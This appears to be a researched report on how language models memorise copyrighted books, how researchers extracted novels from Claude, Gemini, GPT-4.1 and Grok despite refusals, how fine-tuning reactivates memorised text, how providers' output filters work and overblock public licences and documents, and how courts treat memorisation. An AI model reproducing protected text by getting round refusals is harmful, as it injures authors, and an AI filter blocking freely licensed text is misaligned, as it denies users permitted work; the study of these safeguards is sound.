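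GPT-4.1 may have been somewhat less reluctant to recite the two free books, which were among the easiest to get it to continue. The eight copyrighted books it eventually continued took between 24 and 9,949 attempts, but *The Hobbit* took only 24 and *Beloved* took 42. Success depended partly on luck, and the failed attempts include replies that didn't match the book. Claude's results show no such pattern, since it needed just 6 attempts for each of five copyrighted books, fewer than for *Frankenstein*.

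Copyright status made no visible difference once Claude had started a book. It reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two in the public domain and two under copyright. Grok's only refusal partway through a book came after 23 requests to continue *1984*, when it offered to continue in a way that "respects the source material". It never refused to continue *Frankenstein* or the copyrighted Harry Potter.

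The researchers also tried *Gatsby* on ChatGPT's website and obtained the first four chapters, which they could not reliably do through the API. One would expect to get these chapters if an output filter listed only copyrighted passages, or if no filter checked for books at all. Trying a copyrighted book that the model had memorised equally well would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

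Refusing to recite *Frankenstein* is a mild case of overblocking, because readers can easily find the book free online. A provider could avoid it by keeping a list of works that are out of copyright, but the list would have to vary by country. *1984*, for instance, is out of copyright in Britain but still protected in the United States. A provider doesn't need such a list if it trains the model to refuse anything that looks like a request for a whole book.

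### What the companies said

Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's app, but Anthropic may have been retiring an old model anyway. When the researchers checked again on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

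*AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* (Heikkilä, 2026), a *Financial Times* article, reports that Anthropic called the technique impractical for normal users and said it took more effort than buying the book. Anthropic added that its model learns from patterns and does not store copies of specific datasets. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not reply to the newspaper, and no company agreed to an interview for *The Atlantic*'s *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026).

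Anthropic is right that extraction takes effort. Extracting Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120 in API fees, many times the price of a paperback. The argument would be weaker for Google, since extracting three-quarters of the same book from Gemini cost $2.44 and there were no refusals to overcome. The price affects how many people will extract a book, but not whether the model has memorised it.

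All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the results can't be carried over to their successors. A newer model may have memorised more, but its provider may also have improved the safeguards.

### Models that decline until someone retrains them

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples for a particular task. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn summaries of a plot into full prose, as a company that sells a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books.

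All three models normally decline to recite long passages of copyrighted books. The prompts summarised what happens in a passage without quoting it at any length. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote scenes that fitted these summaries but never matched more than 26 consecutive words of the originals. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words.

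When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which they had not learned from the fine-tuning examples. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, while simple machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that further training on real literature reactivates what a model memorised in its main training run. The tests with Woolf and the machine-written stories used only that one book, so they support this explanation less firmly than the Murakami results do.

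The 85–90% is not comparable with Claude's 95.8%. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each passage and counted every word that fell within a match of at least five words in any of them. Five-word matches are common, and no single reply had to contain much of the book. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, the models covered 49% of a book on average, but only about 6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the text, came from matches of 50 words or more. The most extreme results are much harder to explain away, such as GPT-4o reproducing 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words.

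### Suppression and removal

Llama 3.1 405B shows most clearly what a provider's later training does to memorised text, because Meta published the model before and after that training. On the same measure, the earlier version covered as much as 92% of a test book, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The finished version covered between 10.5% and 24.5%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished version on Murakami, coverage rose to between 50% and 80%. Meta's training made the model much less likely to recite the books, but most of the text was still recoverable.

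This distinction matters when someone other than the provider can change the weights. The model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as the memorised text, so a customer who fine-tunes the model can weaken the refusals without intending to. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model to improve its writing might cause it to recite published novels.

An output filter can keep working after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that some of Gemini's scores were lower because Google's filter had blocked its replies, so their results are stronger evidence against refusal training than against output filters. Filtering inputs would be harder, because the request would often not reveal which text the model was about to reproduce. Of GPT-4o's copied passages longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the summary described.

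Anyone can run an open model without a filter, so the provider's only protection is to keep the text out of the weights. There is some evidence that editing a model after training can do this. Hakimi and colleagues look for the few components of the network that push it towards the next memorised word, then change what those components contribute and leave the rest of the model alone. In their tests, this made about three-quarters of a set of known passages unrecoverable. Editing goes further than refusal training because the edited model no longer produces the passage even when it continues from the opening instead of refusing.

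This editing method is still some way from removing a book. The passages were 20 tokens long, and a novel the length of the first Harry Potter contains more than 5,000 of those. In their main test, Hakimi and colleagues restored the original weights before each new passage, and their longest series of edits covered 100 requests. They checked only whether the original opening still led to the passage. Liu and colleagues found that 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, so blocking one prompt may leave others that still work. Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the underlying information. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the edited model on unrelated novels and see whether the passages came back.

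A provider could instead leave a book out of the next model's training data, but it would have to find every copy. Of the 81 books Liu and colleagues tested, 80 were in Library Genesis or Books3, another pirated collection. They also searched two large web datasets for the longest passages the models had reproduced. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, which they take as a sign that the companies trained on complete books. But when they ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% had no match. Most of the long passages are therefore on ordinary web pages too, and a provider that deleted the pirated copy would still be training on them.

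## Filters described in developer documentation

Developers who build on another company's model need to know what their software will receive when a filter stops a reply, so Google, Microsoft and Anthropic document their filters at least in part. Microsoft publishes match lengths for several kinds of text on Azure, its cloud platform. Google and Anthropic mainly describe the signal a developer gets.

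### Gemini's recitation stop

Gemini's replies to a developer's software include a field called `finishReason`, which Google describes as the reason why the model stopped generating tokens. Usually the reply was finished or had reached its maximum length. The value RECITATION means that the reply looked too much like existing text. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, part of the documentation for an independent tool that connects software to Gemini, lists separate values for safety, blocklist matches and sensitive personal information. A developer can therefore tell a recitation stop from a block on personal details.

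Another field, `citationMetadata`, holds citations for text in the reply. Google notes in an older reference that this field may contain "recitation information". Google can thus deliver a passage with its source instead of stopping the reply, but it does not say how long the passage must be, or how similar to the source, before it stops the reply.

A developer, Martin_Phee, posted *RECITATION just started out the blue* on Google's forum to ask about a sudden run of these stops. Someone replied that the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the model's training data. Resemblance is a looser test than memorisation, and output can meet it even if the model copied every word from a document the user had just supplied.

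### Azure's protected material detection

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models and others to Azure customers. According to *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024), Microsoft previewed its copyright filter in November 2023 and made it generally available in September 2024, because many customers worried about infringement claims. The filter has one check for text and another for code.

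Microsoft divides the text check into four categories:

| Material | What Microsoft flags | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words | Short excerpts and songs in the public domain |
| News | More than 200 characters, copied or substantially similar | Headlines, brief summaries and public-domain articles |
| WebMD, a health website | More than 200 characters | Short excerpts relevant to the question |
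| Recipes | 40 characters or more of stories, inventive names or descriptions | Ingredient lists and basic instructions |

The 200-character limit for news allows about 35 words of English, and the 40-character limit for songs allows about 7. The recipe rule closely follows copyright law, which gives little or no protection to a list of ingredients but does protect a cook's story about their grandmother.

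The four categories do not include novels or textbooks, but Microsoft's examples of how to use the check include a marketing agency that wants to avoid excerpts from books and a learning platform that wants to avoid copying textbooks. A customer who relied on those examples could expect more protection than the four categories provide.

Microsoft calls the third category "web content", but it consists entirely of pages from webmd.com. Microsoft gives no reason for choosing this site. Its *Content filtering overview* invites owners of text to request protection through a form, so WebMD may have asked. If so, a health blogger unaware of the form would get no protection for equally original writing.

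The code check compares a model's output with public code on GitHub. Microsoft says the database covers all public repositories and describes the threshold as "a significant portion of code". However, it warns in its guide to the standalone version that the index ends on 6 April 2023. An older edition, Microsoft's *Quickstart*, gave 6 November 2021, so Microsoft has moved the date forward at least once. By late 2026 the index was more than three and a half years out of date. The check can't recognise code written after the April 2023 cutoff, which newer models have trained on.

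The version built into Azure's model service may be more current, because Microsoft describes it as "powered by GitHub Copilot" and GitHub updates Copilot's own index every few months.

Azure runs both checks on replies by default, and customers can change the settings. The text check "identifies and blocks" a match, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. For code, customers can block a match, receive it with a citation, or switch the check off. Those who switch it off may lose Microsoft's promise to defend them against copyright claims. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who generate code to keep the check on in either mode and to comply with any licence it cites.

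The effect of a block depends on how the customer's product displays text. If the product waits for the complete reply, it usually receives only the stop reason `content_filter`. If it shows the reply as the model writes, the user will already have seen everything before the match. When the filter isn't working, Azure sends the reply unchecked with an error note for the developer, evidently because Microsoft considers an outage worse than occasionally letting copied text through.

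When the code check finds a match, Microsoft returns the licence and the addresses of the matching repositories. A sample Microsoft response for the text check contains only `"detected": true`, so the developer learns that something matched but not which song or article.

### Claude's content filter

When Anthropic's filter stops a reply, the developer receives the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* says these errors generally result from the company's efforts to stop Claude regurgitating "pre-existing materials". That phrase covers a free software licence as well as a bestselling novel. Anthropic acknowledges that some users get the error when they aren't trying to copy anything, and it welcomes their feedback. It also warns that it may suspend people who repeatedly try to obtain copyrighted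 text, and someone who keeps retrying a blocked licence can't know how Anthropic will interpret the attempts.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes copyright errors from other ways Claude's API can decline a request. Claude may write a refusal itself, which looks like any other reply. A safety classifier, separate software that looks for policy violations, can end a reply with the stop reason "refusal". Copyright checks return error code 400 instead. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* defines this code as a problem with the format or content of the request, which is misleading when the filter has blocked the reply.

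Developers get more information about safety refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, including cybersecurity and biology but not copyright. It also describes how developers can have a request retried automatically on another Claude model when a safety classifier declines it. This option doesn't apply to errors such as copyright blocks, so developers have to arrange those retries separately.

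Programmers using Claude Code are probably the users most likely to encounter the filter, since software projects contain so much standard text. Anthropic's guide advises them to rephrase their message, try a different approach or go back to an earlier point in the session. If the filter acts before Claude starts its answer, Claude Code retries the request once before showing the error. The guide also gives users a command for reporting mistaken cybersecurity flags, but its entry on the content filter doesn't mention that command.

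Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify what text the filter looks for or how long a match must be. The filter may be one of the guardrails that Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to maintain, but the public description is too general to confirm this.

The table compares the filters:

| | Gemini | Azure, text | Azure, code | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content covered** | Text resembling sources in the training data | Lyrics, news, WebMD and recipes | Public GitHub code, up to April 2023 in the standalone service | "Pre-existing materials" |
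| **Match rule** | Not published | 11 words, 40 characters or 200 characters | "A significant portion" | Not published |
| **Who controls it** | Google | The customer | The customer | Anthropic |
| **What the developer is told** | A stop code and sometimes a source | That there was a match | The licence and repository addresses | A general error message |
| **Route of appeal** | Developers ask on Google's forum | Customers can switch it off, and owners can ask Microsoft to add text | Customers can switch it off | Feedback to Anthropic |

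Microsoft's request form is for owners who want more material blocked, but a customer who thinks the text check has wrongly flagged a passage can only change their own settings.

### Blocked licences and public documents

The clearest reports of overblocking concern open-source licences. In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* (September 2025), mccoyb described asking Claude Code to add that licence to a project. Claude tried to download the text, the website refused the request, and the content filter then stopped Claude from writing the licence from memory. In *Tell HN* (May 2026), freedomben reported the same error with the closely related AGPLv3 on three projects, and had reproduced it four times.

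These reports are fairly strong evidence because both users quote the error, the licences are public, and anyone with Claude Code can repeat the request. They don't show how often the filter blocks a licence, since neither user says how many attempts succeeded.

Blocking these licences protects nobody, because the Free Software Foundation, which publishes both, lets anyone copy the text word for word. It forbids changing the text, so programmers need an exact copy. Rephrasing the request, as Anthropic suggests, won't change the words Claude has to write. A better workaround is to have Claude run a command that downloads the file, so the model doesn't have to generate the text.

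Freedomben was beginning to suspect that Anthropic was blocking the licence on purpose. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have chosen passages by how likely Claude is to repeat them, in which case the list would include famous licences unless somebody removed them. Codes of conduct for software projects and well-known Bible verses could be blocked for the same reason. But Anthropic had more than seven months between the two posts to exempt a few famous licences.

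Around the time of the first post, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's API. The filter may have covered only newer models, or different text for each model. Even so, Anthropic was stopping some customers from copying a text that anyone may copy while another customer could extract a copyrighted novel.

Mccoyb also found that Claude could create the licence file when the whole licence was in the prompt. A filter that only compared replies with a list would have stopped that reply too. Anthropic may therefore make an exception for text the user has supplied, though one user's experience isn't enough to establish this. Such an exception would be sensible because repeating supplied text doesn't require memorisation.

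Reports about Gemini suggest that Google makes no such exception, or at least not a reliable one. Martin_Phee was using Gemini to extract information from documents on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website. Gemini processed 3,000 of them in one day without trouble but often stopped the next day, although the prompt hadn't changed. It gave a patent application as the source. Martin_Phee wasn't using that application, but companies may well use the same wording in a patent and in papers for the FDA.

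*finishReason* comes from the developer of a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and police reports uploaded by its users. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly stopped partway through these summaries, and users saw only a generic error. Leases and contracts consist largely of standard clauses, so even a private one will match many pages on the web. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer extracting text from documents had told Gemini in the prompt that they had the rights to use the documents, but it kept stopping. A filter outside the model would probably ignore such a statement, and Google couldn't verify it.

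These accounts are anecdotal, since outsiders can't repeat a test on a private lease and the developers don't report what share of their requests failed. But the accounts describe similar failures with different models and documents, so the problem was probably not limited to one developer's software.

A user in the thread *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* provides a better test by quoting a prompt that triggers the stop. The prompt asks for a function in the programming language PHP that works with a database. Its login details are the sort of placeholders that appear in many tutorials, and the obvious answer probably appears in many of them too. Anyone could have checked the report at the time by running the prompt, though a newer Gemini model may respond differently.

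Martin_Phee was advised to make the prompt as unusual as possible. This might help the PHP programmer, who would accept any function that works, but it is little use to someone who needs the exact words of a government document. Azure customers are in a better position because they can turn off a check that keeps interrupting legitimate work.

### How long a match should be

Consider a filter built from news articles, and this sentence:

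> The company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Reporters have used this sentence, or one very like it, in thousands of articles. It is 11 words and about 65 characters long. If Microsoft applied its 40-character limit for recipes to news, the filter would flag any reply that included the sentence, even in an original press summary. The actual limit for news is 200 characters, so the filter does not flag the sentence.

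The longer limit also lets through a reporter's most distinctive sentence if the copied passage is no more than 200 characters. A user could receive several such sentences from one article if the model put enough of its own words between them. A 40-character limit would catch nearly all of these copies, but also many stock phrases, job titles and names of laws. No limit completely separates original sentences from stock phrases, because some stock phrases are longer than some original sentences.

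Microsoft's use of different limits for different material is a reasonable compromise. It can use a short limit for recipes because it applies that limit only to the creative parts. A provider that uses one length limit for everything has to either let through more copied lyrics or interrupt more responses.

Changing the length limit would not help with licences, because the AGPLv3 has more than 5,000 words and will exceed any practical limit. The provider needs a list of texts that the filter always allows. This would be easy for licences, because programmers reuse a small number of them. Scripture requires more care because, in the United States, anyone may reprint the King James Bible, but the New International Version is under copyright.

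### Whether to publish the blocklist

Microsoft names its categories, but it doesn't say which songs and articles are on its list. Google and Anthropic reveal even less. Authors therefore can't look up whether a filter covers their work, and users who hit a false match can't point to the entry that caused it. Outsiders also can't check whether a provider favours large publishers, business partners or people who have threatened to sue. Publishing the list would help with all of this, and someone would probably have quickly noticed that it included the GPL.

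The strongest argument against publishing is that it could expose private information. A list of leaked passwords would give the passwords to thieves, and a list of people who had asked a chatbot not to discuss them would draw attention to those people. Hashing the names would offer little protection, as the decoding of Copilot's word list showed.

For books and songs, the main risks of disclosure fall on the provider. Publishing the protected passages would distribute the text that the filter exists to suppress, although a list of titles would avoid this. If the provider built the list from its training data, authors could also use the titles to learn which works it had trained on. That gives the company a reason to keep the list secret, but hardly gives the public one. Knowing the exact match length would help people get around the filter, but they can also find it by testing, and Microsoft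 already publishes its limits.

A provider could keep credentials and private names secret while disclosing its filter's categories and match lengths, the number of works on the list and the texts it exempts. It could also let owners check their own work. Microsoft already comes close to this, because its text check accepts any passage that a customer submits, not just a model's output. A songwriter with an Azure account could submit a verse and see whether Microsoft detects it. A negative result would be hard to interpret for a verse close to the 11-word limit, but for a whole song it would be good evidence that the song isn't on the list.

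## What courts and regulators require or reward

US copyright law doesn't require providers to filter memorised text, which is partly why Microsoft, Google and Anthropic can choose what their filters cover. But a filter can help a company win a copyright lawsuit. How much it helps depends on whether the judge finds infringement in the training data, the model's weights or the reply. Most of the large providers have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them to safeguards against copying.

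### Fair use and the two California rulings

In the United States, copying a protected work without permission is legal if it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Fair use is a defence, so the copier has to prove it. Training involves copying whole books and articles, so AI companies need this defence even if their products never repeat a sentence. Filters matter to the defence because a chatbot that recites books looks much more like a replacement for them.

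In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors. He assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word and could have recited them, but still found that the training was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the models and Claude's users to filter both what users typed and what the models wrote. The authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup compared this filtering to Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool shows, and wrote that if users had seen infringing replies, the authors "would have a different case".

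That gives a provider a strong reason to filter, but the ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic's filter worked. Alsup did not need to test it, because the plaintiffs made no claim about Claude's replies. Within three months of the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's API.

Alsup also left open whether a company may copy books to build a filter, because neither side had raised the point. A provider needs a copy of a novel to build software that recognises passages from it, even if it uses a Bloom filter and can argue that the finished filter contains no readable text.

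The filter did not help Anthropic with the issue that proved most expensive, its permanent library of pirated books. Alsup ruled that fair use did not excuse building the library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had further trained the models not to recite certain text, including copyrighted material. Using prompts designed to defeat this training, Meta's expert never got more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests, but only from the Llama model most prone to reciting text. Chhabria concluded that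 Llama could not generate enough of the books "to matter".

Judge Chhabria in effect treated a passage of 50 tokens as too little to matter. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he noted that Llama did not regurgitate any works, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote.

The result also depended on whose books were in the lawsuit. Lemley and Cooper describe an attempt to extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, from Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote a story that named the book's characters but did not reproduce its text. With a similar procedure, the same model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter novel. This version of Llama was not a finished chatbot, so Meta's later training might have prevented such copying. Even so, J.K. Rowling would have had much better evidence than Kadrey.

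Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal. His main concern was market dilution, in which a model trained on biographies, for example, generates so many new ones that people stop buying the originals. The thirteen authors who sued had barely argued this point and offered no evidence for it. A filter for copied text would be no defence, because the new biographies need not contain any. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces competing authors. A provider that stops copied replies has dealt with most of the risk from what its model writes if Alsup is right, but only part of it if Chhabria is.

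### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. According to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, by the law firm Sidley, the Office thinks that copying entire works for training usually weighs against a provider under the third fair use factor. The provider can offset this by showing that it needed the whole works for a transformative purpose and used effective guardrails against reproducing protected text. The Office also considers guardrails relevant to the first factor.

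Under the Office's approach, guardrails have to be effective, so a provider probably could not satisfy this test just by having a filter. A filter that misses a copy with every tenth word changed might not qualify. Companies therefore have a reason to test their filters and keep the results, although those results could also help an opponent in court.

The Office also believes that a model's weights can contain copies of memorised works, even though nobody can read those copies directly (Jenner & Block, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*). On this view, guardrails help to excuse the copy in the weights but don't remove it.

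Judges may find the Copyright Office's report persuasive but don't have to follow it. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) noted in July 2025 that the Office had issued no final version after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, and that it was unclear how much of the report would become policy. Lemley and Cooper, who were still citing the pre-publication version in 2026, object that the Office named no court decision to support its view of model weights.

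### The OpenAI cases in late 2026

Judge Sidney Stein in New York now has to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. The Writers Guilds and the filmmaker Ken Burns support the authors and publishers, while the American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation support OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo lists the US government's brief among 20 that OpenAI quotes in its favour.

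OpenAI argues that its use was fair partly because ChatGPT did not display "any meaningful portion of the books" to users. It cites the small number of copies that experts found in chat logs and its own efforts to prevent copying. Those efforts also help to show the company's purpose, since a company that works to prevent copying is presumably not training its models in order to copy. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its guardrails in the music publishers' lawsuit.

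In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by the model's outputs "under realistic conditions". If Stein agreed, filters would be especially valuable, because ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which have already passed through OpenAI's filter, would probably count for more than the long passages that experts extracted through the API.

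The news publishers also object to having their articles retrieved, some of which may be too new for OpenAI's filter to cover. In a brief of 23 October, they argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

A September 2026 appeals court ruling offers Stein only limited guidance. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing research tool. The ruling doesn't bind Stein because New York is in a different circuit. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reasoning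 in such cases soon.

### When the weights are the copy

By contrast, the Regional Court in Munich found on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced them. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's replies and decided that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the models must have memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics held in a model's weights are a reproduction under German copyright law.

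EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. Förster (2026), a German law professor, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to the memorised lyrics. The court also held OpenAI, not the user, liable for text in ChatGPT's replies that infringes copyright.

If a model's weights count as a copy of the lyrics, an output filter would have protected OpenAI against the claim about replies, but the infringing copy would have remained in the model. A provider would have to keep the lyrics out of the model during training or buy a licence. GEMA wants to sell such licences, and the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, reports that GEMA is seeking fees for both training and outputs.

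Even under the Munich ruling, a provider has a practical reason to filter. GEMA proved that the lyrics were in the models by getting ChatGPT to repeat them, and it would have had much less evidence if a filter had blocked those replies. A court could deal with this by giving a plaintiff's experts access to the unfiltered model.

The Munich ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected memorisation to be the main issue. The first court granted an injunction and ordered OpenAI to disclose information but left damages for later, according to *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a TechnoLlama blog post that finds parts of the reasoning unconvincing. The court chose not to refer the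 case to the EU's Court of Justice, but pointed to a Hungarian case there, C-250/25, that was due to clarify the same rules.

### Blocked prompts in London and retrieval in Delhi

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in a case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The judge decided that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because its weights did not store them. Lemley and Cooper point out that the London case involved a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two decisions conflict less directly than they seem to.

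Getty's London case originally included a complaint about images that Stable Diffusion generated in response to particular prompts. Stability AI blocked those prompts, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial, so the court did not have to decide it. Getty had largely obtained what it wanted, but its case may also have been weak. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, a law firm's commentary, Getty seems to have been unable to show that the model produced nearly identical copies. Getty also withdrew its claim about training.

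Blocking a few known prompts is one of the cheapest safeguards a provider can use, and here it helped end a claim. However, that outcome gives providers little reason to look for copies the plaintiff hasn't found, and a user might still get the same image by rewording the prompt.

In 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled on a lawsuit against OpenAI by the news agency ANI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes this as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright, and calls it a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The paper's title suggests that the difference between memorised and retrieved text mattered to the outcome. If other courts also draw that distinction, providers will benefit from recording which passages a product fetched from the web.

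### Lemley and Cooper's test

No US court has decided whether memorised text in a model's weights is a copy. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley, a law professor, has represented the AI companies in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

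The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed". The work has to be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. An e-book stored as 1s and 0s meets this definition. So does a compressed photograph, because the same file produces the same picture every time. At the other extreme, Microsoft Word can produce the text of *Hamlet* only if the user types it in, so Word does not contain the play.

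Language models fall between these examples. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because the model can generate the book with the same result each time. They could not extract *Sandman Slim*, and they think the model contains no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

The difficult cases are works that a model produces once in, say, a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to an enormous decision tree in which only one path leads to the book. If that path were a stored copy, every other path would seem to be one too, including paths to texts that nobody has ever written. They conclude that the model probably holds the ingredients of the book rather than a copy of it. They acknowledge a good counterargument, that the memorised path may be far more likely than the others, with a probability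 of one in a thousand compared with one in a hundred million for each of the rest.

A passage that a model produces with a probability of one in a thousand can still be easy to extract. Someone who uses software to send the prompt 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). The passage may even be the most probable continuation, since all the others can be far less likely. A method that searches for the most probable sequence will then often find it on the first attempt. How easily someone can extract a work therefore depends on the available tools as well as the model. A model that did not contain a copy of a novel in the legal sense last year could contain one now because a researcher has published a better method.

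A provider's safeguards come in at a later stage of the argument. Even if a model contains a copy, the law ignores copying that is trivial, as when a work of art appears briefly and out of focus in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might treat a memorised book in the same way if guardrails make it very hard for users to obtain. No court has done so, and they cite a study which found that arguments of this type usually fail. They also think that the copy might be fair use. Leaving fair use aside, their test would work roughly like this:

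| How readily the model produces the work | Weights that anyone can download | Hosted model with effective guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word from a short prompt | Probably a copy | A copy, but perhaps a trivial one |
| Only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Probably not a copy | Probably not a copy |
| Never, with current methods | No copy that anyone can show | No copy that anyone can show |

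The main objection to this test is that it rewards hiding text over removing it. Suppose one provider trains with the Goldfish loss, so its model never learns long passages, while another lets its model memorise thousands of novels and adds a filter. Both could end up in much the same legal position. But the second model's weights still contain the novels, and someone who stole the model or a customer who fine-tuned it might be able to extract them. The test could also discourage research, because a provider that bans outsiders from trying to extract books makes it harder to show that extraction is easy.

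Lemley and Cooper also find their result unsatisfying and would prefer a rule based only on whether infringing text reaches people. They point out that trying to remove memorised text from a finished model can damage it in other ways. They also worry about open models, because each download would make another copy of whatever the weights contain. They see no good policy reason to treat a model more harshly just because its developer shares it.

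The objection is most convincing when other people can obtain or change the weights. If a model stays on the provider's servers and the filter works, an author loses few sales to the hidden copy. If anyone can download the model, the provider can't hide the text behind a filter, and the test does give it a reason to keep books out of the weights.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet this requirement. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to:

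- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it;
- collect only material they can lawfully access when they crawl the web, without getting around paywalls;
- respect machine-readable notices from owners who have opted out of text and data mining;
- reduce the risk that their models produce infringing outputs;
- name a contact for copyright owners and deal with their complaints.

To meet the commitment on outputs, signatories must use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. These duties apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others, so a filter only in its own chatbot would probably not be enough. For a downloadable model,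 the safeguards would have to be in the weights.

The code lets a provider suppress memorised text without removing it from the model, but following the code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. A company could filter its outputs well enough to meet its commitments and still lose a copyright case in Munich because its model contained the lyrics.

The code sets no maximum failure rate or standard test, and it doesn't require signatories to publish what their filters cover. It requires them to put their copyright policy in a single document and encourages them to publish a summary. An independent songwriter may find the complaints procedure more useful, because they could report copied lyrics without suing.

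OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. Whether a company signed was a poor guide to how its model behaved that summer, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 both continued copyrighted novels when Ahmed and colleagues asked them to.

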